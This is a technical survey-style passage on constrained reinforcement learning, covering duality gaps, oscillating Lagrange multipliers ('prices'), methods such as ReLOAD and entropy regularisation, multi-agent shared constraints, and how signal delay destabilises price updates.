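A duality gap does not cause the cycling. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a CMDP with bounded rewards has no gap if it satisfies Slater's condition. The proof averages the occupancy measures of two policies that are optimal for different budgets. The result is the occupancy measure of another policy, which earns the average of the two rewards and meets the average of the two budgets. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and with Slater's condition this implies strong duality.

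The gap of 4 in the earlier example, where two agents could each choose only 0 or 4 units, closes for the same reason. If agent 2 may randomise and the limit applies to expected use, it can buy 4 units half the time. Expected use is then 6 and expected utility is 20, the lowest value of g, although actual use still switches between 4 and 8 units.

Paternain and colleagues also analysed training when the agent learns a new policy after every price change. They assume the learning algorithm comes within a fixed error δ of the best payoff at every price. The dual value g(λ) then approaches the optimal reward, up to an error that depends on δ, the price step and how well the agent's policy class can represent arbitrary policies. This does not prove that the agent's behaviour converges or respects the budget. In the two-action example, g reaches the correct value of 0.5 at a price of 1, but p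 could take any value at that price.

The error from the policy class grows with 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a small error in representing policies can be multiplied by a hundred. Paternain and colleagues point out that neural network policies usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Meeting the budget may require an even mixture of two very different actions, which a bell curve cannot represent.

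In the test, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal and, with 99% probability, avoid an unsafe bridge. When a shortest-path algorithm found the best policy at every price, the duality gap fell to practically zero. With a single policy gradient step per price update, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. Policies that grouped many grid squares together left larger gaps, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task.

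A zero duality gap also depends on a known model of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must allow for the worst case. The best policy again jumps from one action to another at a threshold price, but here there is a duality gap, which disappears if the transition probabilities are known.

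### ReLOAD and the last-iterate problem

For several years, researchers usually trained a policy and a price together and then deployed the final policy, even though the guarantees covered only the average of the policies over training. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could be misleading, using a simulated walker trained to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

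Averaging the policies themselves is difficult. The average of many occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, but averaging neural network parameters does not produce that policy, and in their experiments it failed to converge. An agent could instead store every policy from training and pick one at random for each use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and meets the limit only on average over the random choice, so any single policy may violate it badly.

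ReLOAD uses the optimistic steps described earlier. The agent extrapolates its estimate of each action's value, net of priced costs, and the price-setter extrapolates the measured cost. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that optimism on one side is not enough in general for last-iterate convergence, but that optimism on both sides is enough when the agent optimises its occupancy measure directly. They have no corresponding theory for neural network policies.

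The simplest ReLOAD experiment is in effect the two-action example with a threshold of 1/2. The standard method circled the equilibrium, while ReLOAD reached it. This held with a table of values and, apart from some noise, with a neural network. In another experiment, the agent catches falling balls but may spend only limited time on the left of the screen. The standard agent either stayed on the left too long or ignored the balls that fell there. The ReLOAD agent waited on the right until the last moment before moving left to catch them.

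Moskovitz and colleagues also found that an existing benchmark had avoided oscillations because its thresholds were set at extreme values. They argue informally that a threshold near either end of the possible range pushes the price in only one direction. In the two-action example, the price can never fall with a budget of 0 and can never rise with a budget of 1. With a budget b between 0 and 1, an optimal responder uses the resource in a share b of rounds, so its use has a variance of b(1 − b), which is largest at b = 0.5.

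ReLOAD was tested on five simulated control tasks with constraints that made standard agents oscillate. Each agent's score was its task reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD finished with a higher score than every alternative tested, including PID price control and a price fixed at its estimated optimum. The walker learned to move forward on its knees, a single behaviour that satisfied both the task and the constraint. Because the tasks were chosen because they cause oscillation, the results do not show how common oscillation is.

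### Smoothing the response

Entropy regularisation removes the jump. It adds a bonus of τ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which makes the agent prefer some randomness. In the two-action example, the best response becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^{−(1−λ)/τ}).

With τ = 0.1, the agent uses the resource 73% of the time at a price of 0.9 and 27% of the time at 1.1. Each price now has one best response, and a price of 1 leads to the correct policy.

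The bonus also provides damping. When the agent uses multiplicative weights with the bonus included, the damping ratio near equilibrium is τ√(k_x/k_λ), where k_x is the agent's learning speed and k_λ is the speed of the price. A smooth return to equilibrium therefore requires the agent to learn at least 1/τ² times as fast as the price moves, or 100 times as fast at τ = 0.1. In larger problems, the bonus reduces reward somewhat, so an accurate solution needs a small τ. But a small τ weakens the damping, so the price has to move more slowly.

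Lu and colleagues, in an article from October 2026, turn this approach into a guarantee for CMDPs with several constraints. Their agent takes an entropy-regularised natural policy gradient step, a form of policy update closely related to multiplicative weights. The price also decays slightly in proportion to its own size, as in Tampubolon and Boche's scheme. The proof tracks how far the policy lags behind its best response to the current price. With one policy step per price step, the lag obeys

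new lag ≤ (1 + γ)/2 × (old lag + effect of the price change).

At γ = 0.9, each policy step removes at least 5% of the policy's lag behind its best response, and a steadily moving price leaves a lag of at most 19 times the effect of one price change. Small price steps therefore keep the policy close enough to its best response for the price to converge.

The table gives the number of policy gradient evaluations needed for an error of ε in both reward and constraints, ignoring logarithmic factors except in the second row. The first two rows follow Lu and colleagues' summary of 2023 methods by Ding, Wei and colleagues. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists Slater's condition among the assumptions of both methods, and Lu and colleagues also assume it.

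| Method | Evaluations | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised, Ding and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | One constraint; every state must be a possible starting state |
| Optimistic, Ding and colleagues | ln(1/ε) | As above; the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded |
| Lu and colleagues, near-optimal response to every price | 1/ε² | About ln(1/ε) policy steps per price step |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per price step | 1/ε⁵ | None |
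| Lu and colleagues, one policy step, good initial policy | 1/ε^3.5 | The agent first learns a near-optimal response to the initial price |

Reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many evaluations in the third row, 100,000 times as many in the fourth and 3,200 times as many in the fifth. For their rates, Lu and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions and exact policy updates. For policies built from a fixed set of features, the fastest single-step rate holds only if the features represent action values to within an error of order ε⁴.

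The "last iterate" that the algorithm returns in these results also comes from running further policy steps at the final price, so it is not quite the policy that the agent was using when training stopped. These extra steps work because the regularised agent has a unique best response.

On a problem with one state and two actions, Lu and colleagues' method converged while a standard method oscillated. With a single state, however, one of their policy steps reaches the best response exactly, so this experiment tests the smoothing and not the policy's ability to follow a moving price. In two further tests, on small grids of 21 and 25 states, their method converged without oscillating and faster than five alternatives, including ReLOAD.

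A price-setter can cause jumps too. For a fixed policy, its objective is linear in the price (*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so a price-setter that optimised it exactly would switch between the lowest and highest permitted prices, even with perfect cost measurements. A quadratic penalty on the price makes the price-setter's response continuous. Small price steps also avoid this switching, but the price and the policy can still cycle.

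### What training adds

In practice, the price-setter has to estimate average cost from samples. If an agent in the two-action example uses the resource 55% of the time, nearly one in five 100-step batches will show use at or below the 50% budget. Larger batches reduce this error but take longer to collect. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that if the agent keeps learning while a batch accumulates, the early samples come from an outdated policy, but if it stops learning, it needs many more steps of experience overall.

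Outdated prices cause a similar problem inside the agent. Many reinforcement learning agents include a critic, a learned estimate of the future payoff from each action. A critic trained on reward minus priced cost has the old price built into its estimates. For example, using a resource might gain 0.2 at a price of 0.8 and lose 0.2 at a price of 1.2. If the price rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the agent keeps using the resource until its critic's estimates adjust, and the price rises further in the meantime.

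The usual solution is to train separate critics for reward and cost and combine them at the current price. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) does this because its price, λ, may change rapidly. It also divides the agent's objective by 1 + λ, since a high price would otherwise make policy updates large enough to destabilise learning. Some delay remains because the cost critic estimates future use under recent behaviour and has to relearn when the policy changes.

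Critics add a third timescale. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard conditions, under which the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the price slowest. The policy then converges to a local optimum, which may be far from the best policy. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) describes the three-timescale problem as difficult to optimise in practice.

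The price can also change too slowly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the instability of these methods to prices that lag behind rapid changes in the policy. It finds that the problem is worse when a neural network sets a different price for each state. The network may set too high a price for safe states that resemble dangerous ones, and it may lose the right price for a dangerous state that the agent has stopped visiting.

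Exploration also uses the resource. Suppose the agent in the two-action example picks an action at random 10% of the time, whatever the price. It then uses the resource in at least 5% of steps, so no price can bring its use within a 4% budget, and the price rises without limit. Entropy regularisation avoids this because its randomness responds to the price. With τ = 0.1, use falls to 4% at a price of about 1.32. If the agent stops exploring after training, its use changes, and a price that suited it during training may no longer be right.

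## Many reinforcement learning agents under one shared constraint

A single reinforcement learning agent has to adapt to a moving price. When several agents learn under one limit, each also has to adapt to the others, because their behaviour can change its rewards and the situations it encounters. Slowing the price does not remove this difficulty, just as fixing the charges did not stop the earlier games from cycling.

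The effect appears in a small game where two agents each choose to act or wait in every round. The team earns 2 if both act, 1 if both wait and 0 if only one acts. It uses one unit of a shared resource when both act and none otherwise, and its average use must not exceed 0.5 units per round. At a price of λ per unit, the team nets 2 − λ if both act, 1 if both wait and 0 if only one acts.

Each agent's better choice depends on what the other does. If agent 2 acts with probability q, agent 1 gains by acting when q is above 1/(3 − λ), which is 1/3 at a price of 0 and 1/2 at a price of 1. At every price below 2, it is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to act and also for both to wait, so the price alone does not determine how the agents respond.

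Suppose both agents start by acting, at a price of 0 with η = 0.1. Use is 0.5 units above the limit, so the price rises by 0.05 per round. Neither agent has a reason to stop until the price passes 2, about 40 rounds later. Both then wait, and the price falls back to 0. But acting alone earns nothing, so neither agent starts again, and the team earns 1 per round while the resource goes unused. A single controller choosing for both agents would have them act when the price is below 1 and wait when it is above 1.

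In larger problems, even the weaker guarantee of low regret may be impossible to achieve. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, by Foster, Golowich and Kakade, studies games where rewards and future states depend on everyone's actions. It shows that in standard Markov games, no algorithm can guarantee every agent no regret when all the agents run it independently. Such algorithms do exist for one-shot games and for some restricted kinds of regret. The earlier proof that average behaviour approaches the optimum assumes low regret, so it may not apply here.

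### Which agent caused the excess

If the limit applies to the sum of the agents' use, the price assigns responsibility to each agent by charging it for its own units. An agent that learned from the team's total charge would struggle to detect its own effect. When 100 agents each independently use one unit half the time, total use has a standard deviation of 5 units. An agent would have to try each of its two choices about 200 times before the one-unit difference in average total use was twice its standard error.

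Under other limits, resource use can't be divided so neatly among the agents. In the act-or-wait game, the team uses a unit of the resource only when both agents act, so either could prevent that use by waiting. A common solution is the difference reward, which compares the team's result with what it would have been without a given agent. When both agents act, this method charges each of them for the whole unit. This still gives each agent the right incentive, but the charges add up to twice the team's actual use.

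### The multi-agent duality gap

Agents that randomise independently cannot produce every mixture of joint behaviour. In the act-or-wait game, the best plan is for both agents to act in half the rounds and both to wait in the other half, which earns 1.5 per round. If the agents flip separate coins, only one of them will act in some rounds. The best they can do within the limit is to act with probability 0.71 each, which earns only 1.09 per round.

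Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this restriction can create a duality gap. At any fixed price, some deterministic policy is optimal for the team, just as for a single agent. Such a policy has no randomness to coordinate, so the agents can follow it independently without losing reward. The dual problem therefore has the same value as for a single controller who chooses everyone's actions. The single controller's problem has no duality gap, as Paternain and colleagues showed, so the dual value equals the best reward the team could earn by randomising jointly.

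The gap is therefore the reward the team loses by randomising independently, about 0.41 in the act-or-wait game. Chen and colleagues' own counterexample has two safety constraints and a gap of 3/4. In both cases, the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex, because no pair of independent policies can produce the average of the occupancy measures for "both act" and "both wait". Independence imposes quadratic equations on the occupancy measure, and the resulting problem has no known polynomial-time algorithm, although such algorithms exist when there is only one agent or no limit.

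No price leads the agents to the best independent policy, in which each acts with probability 0.71. At a price of 1, that policy nets 0.59, while both acting or both waiting nets 1. This outcome is worse than in the single-agent case with two actions, where the correct mixture was at least among the best responses at the threshold price.

Chen and colleagues also reanalysed the usual method, in which the team solves the priced problem almost exactly before each price update. Over T iterations, the bound on lost reward shrinks like 1/√T, but the bound on constraint violation includes a term of twice the duality gap that does not shrink. They propose an alternative without prices, whose error bound has a different term that may not vanish. In one of their examples, every policy from the price-based method breaks the constraints, while the alternative converges to the optimum. In another, the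 price-based method does better.

The gap arises only when rewards, resource use or transitions depend on the agents' joint actions. When each agent's reward, use and next state depend only on its own state and action, and the limit applies to expected total use, the expected totals are sums of one term per agent. Correlation between agents does not change these terms, so independent policies can achieve as much expected reward as jointly randomised ones, and the gap is zero. Many resource-sharing problems are of this kind, including the original two-agent example if its limit applies to expected use.

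Another way to avoid independent policies is to treat a very large population as a whole. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024) do this in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*. According to Chen and colleagues, this approach replaces the separate policies with one centralised policy. The price rule can then operate on the approximate problem.

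### Potential games with a shared limit

Agents with different rewards cannot always agree on a best policy, so researchers often look for a Nash equilibrium instead. An equilibrium is easier to find in a Markov potential game, which extends potential games to settings where the state changes. If only one agent changes its policy, its expected reward and the potential function change by the same amount. The simplest case is a team with a common reward.

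Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that strong duality can fail in these games too, so their algorithm does not rely on a common price. It solves a CMDP for each agent with the other policies held fixed, then makes the change that improves the potential most. They proved that it converges to a Nash equilibrium when the states and actions are finite and each episode has a fixed length, and that the agents can explore safely during learning.

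In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (2025), Feng, Dorothy and Fu returned to prices under a stronger version of Slater's condition. This version requires that each agent can bring the cost below the limit by some margin on its own, whatever the other agents do. To check this, their algorithm sets each agent against all the others in a zero-sum game, where the agent tries to lower the cost and the others try to raise it.

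Under this condition, they claim strong duality and give a price-based method. Each iteration finds a Nash equilibrium to within ε at the current price, then updates the price. The final policy is drawn at random from those produced during the run. They state that the expected gain from switching to a better permitted policy and the expected constraint violation are both of order ε + 1/√T. Giving later iterations more weight improves the 1/√T terms by a logarithmic factor. With an existing method for finding the equilibria, the total number of samples is of order 1/ε⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors.

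The condition excludes most capacity limits. In the original example, agent 1 could use all 6 units, and agent 2 could not then bring total use below the limit. If 100 agents can each use one unit and the limit is 50, no single agent can bring use below the limit when the other 99 are using the resource.

The strong duality claim also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' result. The act-or-wait game meets the stronger condition, since either agent can cut use to zero by waiting, yet it has a duality gap of 0.41. Feng and colleagues' proof assumes that the outcomes of all joint policies form a convex set, but the outcomes of independent policies do not form one.

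Their rate for violations has a separate problem. It applies to a measure that adds up the overuse of each policy in the run without letting underuse elsewhere offset it. The single agent with two actions from the previous section is a one-player potential game, and it meets their condition because the agent can always wait. But if the agent responds optimally, it eventually exceeds the budget by 0.5 units in half the rounds, so this measure approaches 0.25 instead of zero. The proof appears to go wrong where it chooses a different comparison price for each round, although an earlier step requires one price for the whole run.

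Even a correct guarantee of this kind would allow a poor outcome. In the act-or-wait game, both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium that respects the limit but earns only 1 per round.

### Agreeing on a price without a price-setter

Some teams have no central price-setter, so each agent has to keep its own estimate of the price. Suppose each agent in the original example raises its price when its own use exceeds 3 units, half the capacity, and lowers it otherwise. Agent 1 ends up with a price of 3 and agent 2 with a price of 1. Each then uses 3 units, and total utility is 21 instead of 22.

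The agents can avoid this by averaging their prices in every round. Agent 1's upward steps and agent 2's downward steps then cancel when total use equals 6, so the average price converges to 2. With η = 0.1, the two estimates stay about 0.18 apart. Shrinking the steps over time removes the difference.

Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, use this idea in a network of reinforcement learning agents. Each agent sees the state and all agents' actions, but only its own costs. It averages its price with its neighbours' prices, then adjusts the result using its own estimated cost. The agents share their critics' parameters in the same way. As usual, critics learn fastest, then policies, then prices, with step sizes of t^(−0.6), t^(−0.75) and t^(−0.9) in the experiment.

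The agents' prices provably agree in the limit with probability 1. Their expected squared disagreement is at most a constant times the square of the current price step, so agreement improves as the steps shrink. The common price also provably converges, though the proof gives no rate, and the constraints hold if the price's limit is strictly inside its permitted range.

These results assume that each set of prices leads to a single set of policies, which changes continuously with the prices. The act-or-wait game violates this assumption because it has two equilibria. Kahe and Kebriaei defend the assumption with an argument that applies only near a local optimum, and a team that starts elsewhere may end up at a different optimum.

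They include the duality gap, which they do not try to close, in a bound on how far the equilibrium falls short of the best independent policy. Another term in the bound is the sum of the highest permitted prices, which is at least 1. Since average costs lie between 0 and 1, the loss at an equilibrium with prices inside their range cannot exceed 1 even without the bound. The bound therefore gives no information about the quality of such an equilibrium.

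In the experiment, five producers cooperated in a simulated market with 10 states and 10 output levels per producer, under a limit based on the market price. Their shadow prices converged to a common value, and the constraint violation stayed near zero. The experiment included no rival method for comparison, so it is unclear how much performance the distributed approach loses.

### Coordination graphs

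Averaging prices does not by itself coordinate the agents' actions. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) combines a common price with direct messages between agents. The method divides the team into pairs and learns two value estimates for each pair, one for the task and one for the constraint. The price sets how much weight the constraint gets when the agents choose actions.

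The agents then use Max-Sum, a message-passing method, to look for the best joint action. For each action of one agent in a pair, a message gives the highest value the pair could reach, taking messages from other pairs into account. After 10 rounds of messages, every agent picks the action with the highest total. This avoids searching all the joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with team size. All pairs share one neural network, so a larger team does not need more networks.

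The convergence theorem assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, that rewards are sums over pairs, and that the price moves more slowly than the value estimates. It states that the estimates converge and that the average price approaches its optimal value. Several steps in the argument are only approximate:

- The proof takes strong duality from Paternain and colleagues' single-agent theorem, although it restricts the team to independent policies. Collisions depend on what two agents do together, so there may be a duality gap.
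- Each agent updates its own price within fixed bounds, but the proof treats all these prices as equal to their average. It justifies this by the agents' similarity and identical starting prices.
- The constraint estimate predicts collisions for agents that will ignore the price after the current step, while the real agents continue to take it into account. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees "do not strictly apply to the executed policy".

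The practical version also departs from the theorem's conditions. Its price step is constant while the learning rate for the value estimates decays, so the price eventually adapts faster than the estimates, the reverse of what the theorem requires. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that the speeds are still separated because the price changes only once per episode, but this slows the price only by a fixed factor, which cannot offset a learning rate that goes to zero.

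The experiments used teams of 3 to 10 agents that had to cover landmarks without colliding. Each team size had one trained model, which was then tested at different prices set by hand. With three agents and prices between 0.05 and 1, the team covered 70–82% of the landmarks at a safety level of 93–99%. The method matched or beat the coverage of all five alternatives at any given safety level, although one alternative came close with ten agents.

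At prices of 5 or more, the agents moved erratically to avoid one another and sometimes caused new collisions. An optimal responder's violations never increase with the price, so this happens only because the learned response is imperfect. A price-setter that kept raising the price in response to collisions could therefore cause more of them.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether the price converges. During training, the limit was zero collisions, so the price could rise but never fall. Slater's condition also failed, because no policy can have fewer than zero collisions. The results do show that one trained model can respond usefully to a range of prices.

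### Policies that take the price as an input

An agent can learn in advance how to behave at different prices if its policy takes the price as an input, as in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. After training, the price-setter keeps applying the usual price rule, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to the price without further learning.

The price does not need to settle. In the single-agent example with two actions, cycling was a problem because it could leave the agent with a final policy that broke the limit. Here the trained policy can either use the resource or wait, and the changing price determines which it does, so that average use approaches the budget.

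Fixing the price after training would bring the problem back for both single agents and teams. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) confirms this for teams whose members see only part of their environment, but describes the problem as fairly harmless during learning, because the price keeps adjusting in response to violations.

A moving price can recover the reward that independent policies lose to the duality gap. Suppose both agents in the act-or-wait game learn to act below a price of 1 and wait above it. If the price starts at 0.98 with η = 0.1, it alternates between 0.98 and 1.03, so both agents act in one round and wait in the next. Their average reward is 1.5 and average use is 0.5 units, whereas independent coin flips could earn them at most 1.09. The price gives them a public signal, so they switch together without exchanging messages.

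This works only if the limit applies to average use, because the team uses a full unit in every other round. The agents also need to receive the same price at the same time. If agent 2 received each price one round late, the agents would act together for two rounds and then fail to coordinate for two, which would cut the average reward to 1.

Switching together can be harmful when agents share ordinary capacity. If 100 agents with the same policy each use one unit when the price is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1, total use jumps between 0 and 100 as the price crosses 1. If each agent instead decided by flipping its own fair coin, total use would usually stay between 40 and 60. Average use would be the same in both cases if the price were below 1 half the time.

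Amaya-Corredor and colleagues describe, but have not tested, a version of their method that takes the price as an input. Each training episode starts with a price drawn at random from a fixed range, so the value estimates refer to the policy the agents will follow at that price. This would remove the mismatch in their constraint estimates, but the network would have to learn about every price as well as every situation. They expect this version to need more training data.

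### Freezing the policies

Once a policy can respond to different prices, it can stop learning. In the Amazon study *Ready from Day 1*, the ordering policies stay fixed and only the planner learns. The planner builds a model of how the population's total use of inbound warehouse capacity responds to a common price, then uses the model to set that price.

Wang and colleagues report forecast errors 16–19% lower than their baseline's and, when the population changed, 20–51% fewer capacity violations. The reduction in violations matters because a population change alters the response the planner is trying to predict.

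Freezing the policies removes much of the stability problem. The agents no longer change one another's learning environment, and the planner can change the price without waiting for them to adapt. The loop gain also no longer drifts because of learning, so the planner can estimate it from past responses. In the original example, a planner that knows total use is 10 − 2λ can set the price to 2 without trying any others first.

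Large populations can also smooth out the jumps in individual policies. Suppose each of 500,000 agents uses one unit until the price reaches its threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Raising the price by 0.01 then reduces total use by about 2,500 units, or 0.5% of the maximum. If all the agents had the same threshold, the same increase could cut use from 500,000 units to zero.

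The planner still has to notice when its model is out of date. If a third agent with the same utility function as agent 2 joined the original example, total use would become 14 − 3λ. A planner that kept charging 2 would see the agents use 8 units when capacity is 6. The correct price would be about 2.67.

Frozen policies also cannot adapt to conditions absent from training, such as much higher prices or a change in customer demand. Retraining them would change how they respond to the price, and the planner would then have to learn the new response. Past prices can matter even between retraining runs, because stock ordered at an earlier price may still be on its way to the warehouse.

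## How delay in the price signal causes oscillation

Most price-setters face some delay between changing a price and seeing its effect. For example, stock already on its way to a warehouse reflects an old price. A new price takes time to reach the agents, and data on how much they use takes time to come back. Averaging adds to the delay, since an average over the last ten minutes roughly describes the situation five minutes ago. During the delay, the price-setter keeps correcting an error that the agents may already have dealt with, so the price can oscillate even if every agent responds optimally.

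### The delay equation

Suppose the two agents in the running example move immediately to their best responses, but the price-setter only knows how much they used at the price of τ units of time ago. That amount is 10 − 2λ(t − τ), and the price changes at k_λ times its excess over the capacity of 6. If e is the price minus its equilibrium value of 2, then

e′(t) = −g e(t − τ), with g = 2k_λ.

The gain g (not the dual function g(λ) of earlier sections) is the rate at which the price corrects an error once the agents have reacted. Only the total delay matters, so a price that arrives 3 seconds late and usage figures that take 2 seconds to return have the same effect on the price as a single 5-second delay.

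The equation has solutions of the form e^{st} if s = −g e^{−sτ}. Writing z for sτ turns this into

z e^z = −gτ,

so the behaviour depends only on the product gτ. For real z, the left-hand side is never lower than −1/e, its value at z = −1. If gτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, a price that has been constant until now approaches equilibrium from one side. If gτ is larger, every solution is complex and the price oscillates.

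The oscillations die away as long as gτ stays below a second threshold, π/2, or about 1.57. At that threshold a wave neither grows nor shrinks, so s is an imaginary number iω, which requires cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = g sin(ωτ). The smallest solution is ωτ = π/2, which gives ω = g and so gτ = π/2. The delay at this threshold, π/(2g), is called the loop's delay margin. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Hopf bifurcation analysis in a dual model of Internet congestion control algorithm*, derive the same critical delay for the price on a network link and prove that small disturbances die away at every shorter delay.

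A full cycle at the threshold lasts 2π/ω, or 4τ, so the usage figures are a quarter of a cycle old. When the price reaches equilibrium, the figures still reflect its last peak or trough, so the price is moving fastest at the point where it should stop.

At k_λ = 1, the price in the example does not overshoot for delays up to 0.18, and it settles for delays below 0.79. If the delay is 0.5 and the price has been 0 for a long time, it reaches 2 before the price-setter learns of any cutback. It then continues to 3, falls to 1.53 and turns back up, with smaller swings each time.

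### Delay counted in rounds

When the price moves in rounds, suppose each update uses the agents' response to the price of d rounds earlier. The loop gain is G = 2η in the example, and the error follows

e_{t+1} = e_t − G e_{t−d}.

At the stability limit, the error is a steady wave that advances by some angle θ per round. Such a wave changes by 2 sin(θ/2) times its own size in one round, so G must equal 2 sin(θ/2). The change must also point directly against the error of d rounds ago, which requires (d + ½)θ = π/2. Together, these conditions give the limit

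G < 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)).

Updating in rounds therefore acts like an extra half round of delay. Avoiding any overshoot requires G ≤ dᵈ/(d + 1)^{d+1}, the discrete counterpart of the 1/e limit.

| Delay in rounds | Largest η without overshoot | Limit on η for the price to settle | Length of a cycle at that limit, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.31 | 10 |
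| 4 | 0.041 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.075 | 42 |

Without delay, a step of 0.5 brought the price to equilibrium in a single update. With a delay of one round, the same step produces prices of 0, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 0, in a cycle that repeats forever. The price reaches its equilibrium value of 2 twice in every cycle, but moves past it each time because the update uses old usage figures.

With a delay of two rounds, a step of 0.5 is above the limit, and the equation predicts swings that grow forever. In the example, the floors at zero again stop this growth, so the price swings between 0 and 6 and total use swings between 0 and 10 units.

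### Learning as a second lag

Gradient learners respond late even if the price reaches them immediately, because they change their use in small steps. To combine this lag with signal delay, control engineers follow a wave in the price once around the loop and compare what returns with what set out. This comparison is the open loop. If the agents and the price both adjust at speed 1, it is

2e^{−sτ} / (s(1 + s)).

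The factor 1/s represents the price accumulating excess use, e^{−sτ} represents the signal delay, and 2/(1 + s) represents the agents' gradual reaction, which eventually changes use by 2 units per unit change in price. For best responders, this last factor would be 2.

The price corrects errors by pushing against them, but a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the same direction as the error. An oscillation therefore sustains itself when the correction is half a cycle late and as large as the original error. Half a cycle is 180 degrees of phase. The price accumulates excess use, rising until the excess is gone, and this always adds 90 degrees of lag. That leaves 90 degrees for all other delays combined before the correction is half a cycle late.

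With best responders, the wave returns at full strength when its frequency ω is 2. Signal delay can use the whole allowance of 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, so the delay margin is π/4, or 0.79. With gradient learners, the strength condition is

ω√(1 + ω²) = 2,

which gives ω = 1.25. At that frequency, learning takes up arctan(1.25), or about 51 degrees. Signal delay can use only the remaining 39 degrees, or 0.67 radians, and 0.67 divided by 1.25 gives a delay margin of 0.54. To the price-setter, an agent that has not yet reacted to a new price looks much like one that has not yet received it, which is why the two lags draw on the same allowance.

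Slow learning also has a compensating effect, because slow learners barely react to fast waves. This lowers the frequency at which the loop can sustain itself, and at a lower frequency each degree of phase corresponds to a longer time. For agents with the same curvature and learning speed, the delay margin satisfies

g × delay margin = φ / sin φ,

where φ is the phase in radians that learning leaves for the signal. The right-hand side is close to 1 for very slow learners and rises to π/2 for best responders. A price-setter who keeps gτ below 1 is therefore safe at any learning speed, and the delay margin in the example never falls below 0.5. Oscillations can still take a long time to die away. When the agents learn at a tenth of the speed of the price, the damping ratio is only 0.11 even without a delay.

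This reassurance holds only if learning consists of a single lag. If the agents instead react to a running average of the price, and that average adjusts at speed 1, then at a frequency of 1 the averaging and the learning each add 45 degrees of phase lag, and the oscillation goes around the loop with its amplitude unchanged. The delay margin is therefore zero, and oscillations persist even without any signal delay. In a reinforcement learning agent, a critic whose estimates still reflect old prices can add a similar second lag.

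At the stability limit, a cycle lasts four times the signal delay with best responders, but about nine times the delay with the gradient learners above. A price-setter who knows the delay and sees cycles much longer than four times that can therefore suspect that the agents are slow to adapt.

A surcharge on current excess use, as in an augmented Lagrangian, can restore some of the delay margin because agents start to react before the price has built up. In the example with gradient learners, a surcharge weight of ρ = 0.5 raises the margin from 0.54 to 0.87. A weight of 2 lowers it to 0.43, because the surcharge is also based on old information and strong reactions to it cause overshooting. Agents can also compensate by using learning rules that predict, which the next section covers.

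### Gains matched to the round trip

Because stability depends on gτ, a gain that is safe on a local network can be far too high between continents. Setting the gain in inverse proportion to the delay keeps gτ constant, but a loop with ten times the delay then takes ten times as long to settle.

Senders in a network may have different delays, and a central rule based on all of them would be impractical. Johari and Tan (2001), in *End-to-end congestion control for the Internet*, derived stability results in which each sender needs to know only its own round-trip delay. They fully characterised local stability and the rate of convergence for one user and one resource. According to Ding and colleagues, Massoulié later extended such local results to general networks with unequal delays.

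Paganini, Doyle and Low (2001), in *Scalable Laws for Stable Network Congestion Control*, designed a decentralised system that remains stable for any network layout and any delay. It uses information already available in networks and a small amount of extra signalling. Paganini, Wang and colleagues (2003), in *Congestion control for high performance, stability and fairness in general networks*, sought high utilisation, short queues, stability and fairness among users. The first of their two families of control laws achieves the first three for arbitrary networks and delays.

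Scaling the gain to the delay is more difficult when the agents are learners. A sender can measure its round-trip time by timing an acknowledgement, but learning speed is harder to estimate. An agent that scales its gain to the signal delay alone leaves out the lag from learning, which may be the larger of the two.

Unequal delays are not necessarily worse than equal ones. Abuthahir and Raina (2019), in *Stability and non-linear dynamics of Dual congestion control schemes with two delays*, use a theorem for two senders who react equally strongly to the price. Applied to best responders in the running example at k_λ = 1, it gives the exact condition

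(τ₁ + τ₂) cos(π(τ₁ − τ₂) / (2(τ₁ + τ₂))) < π/2.

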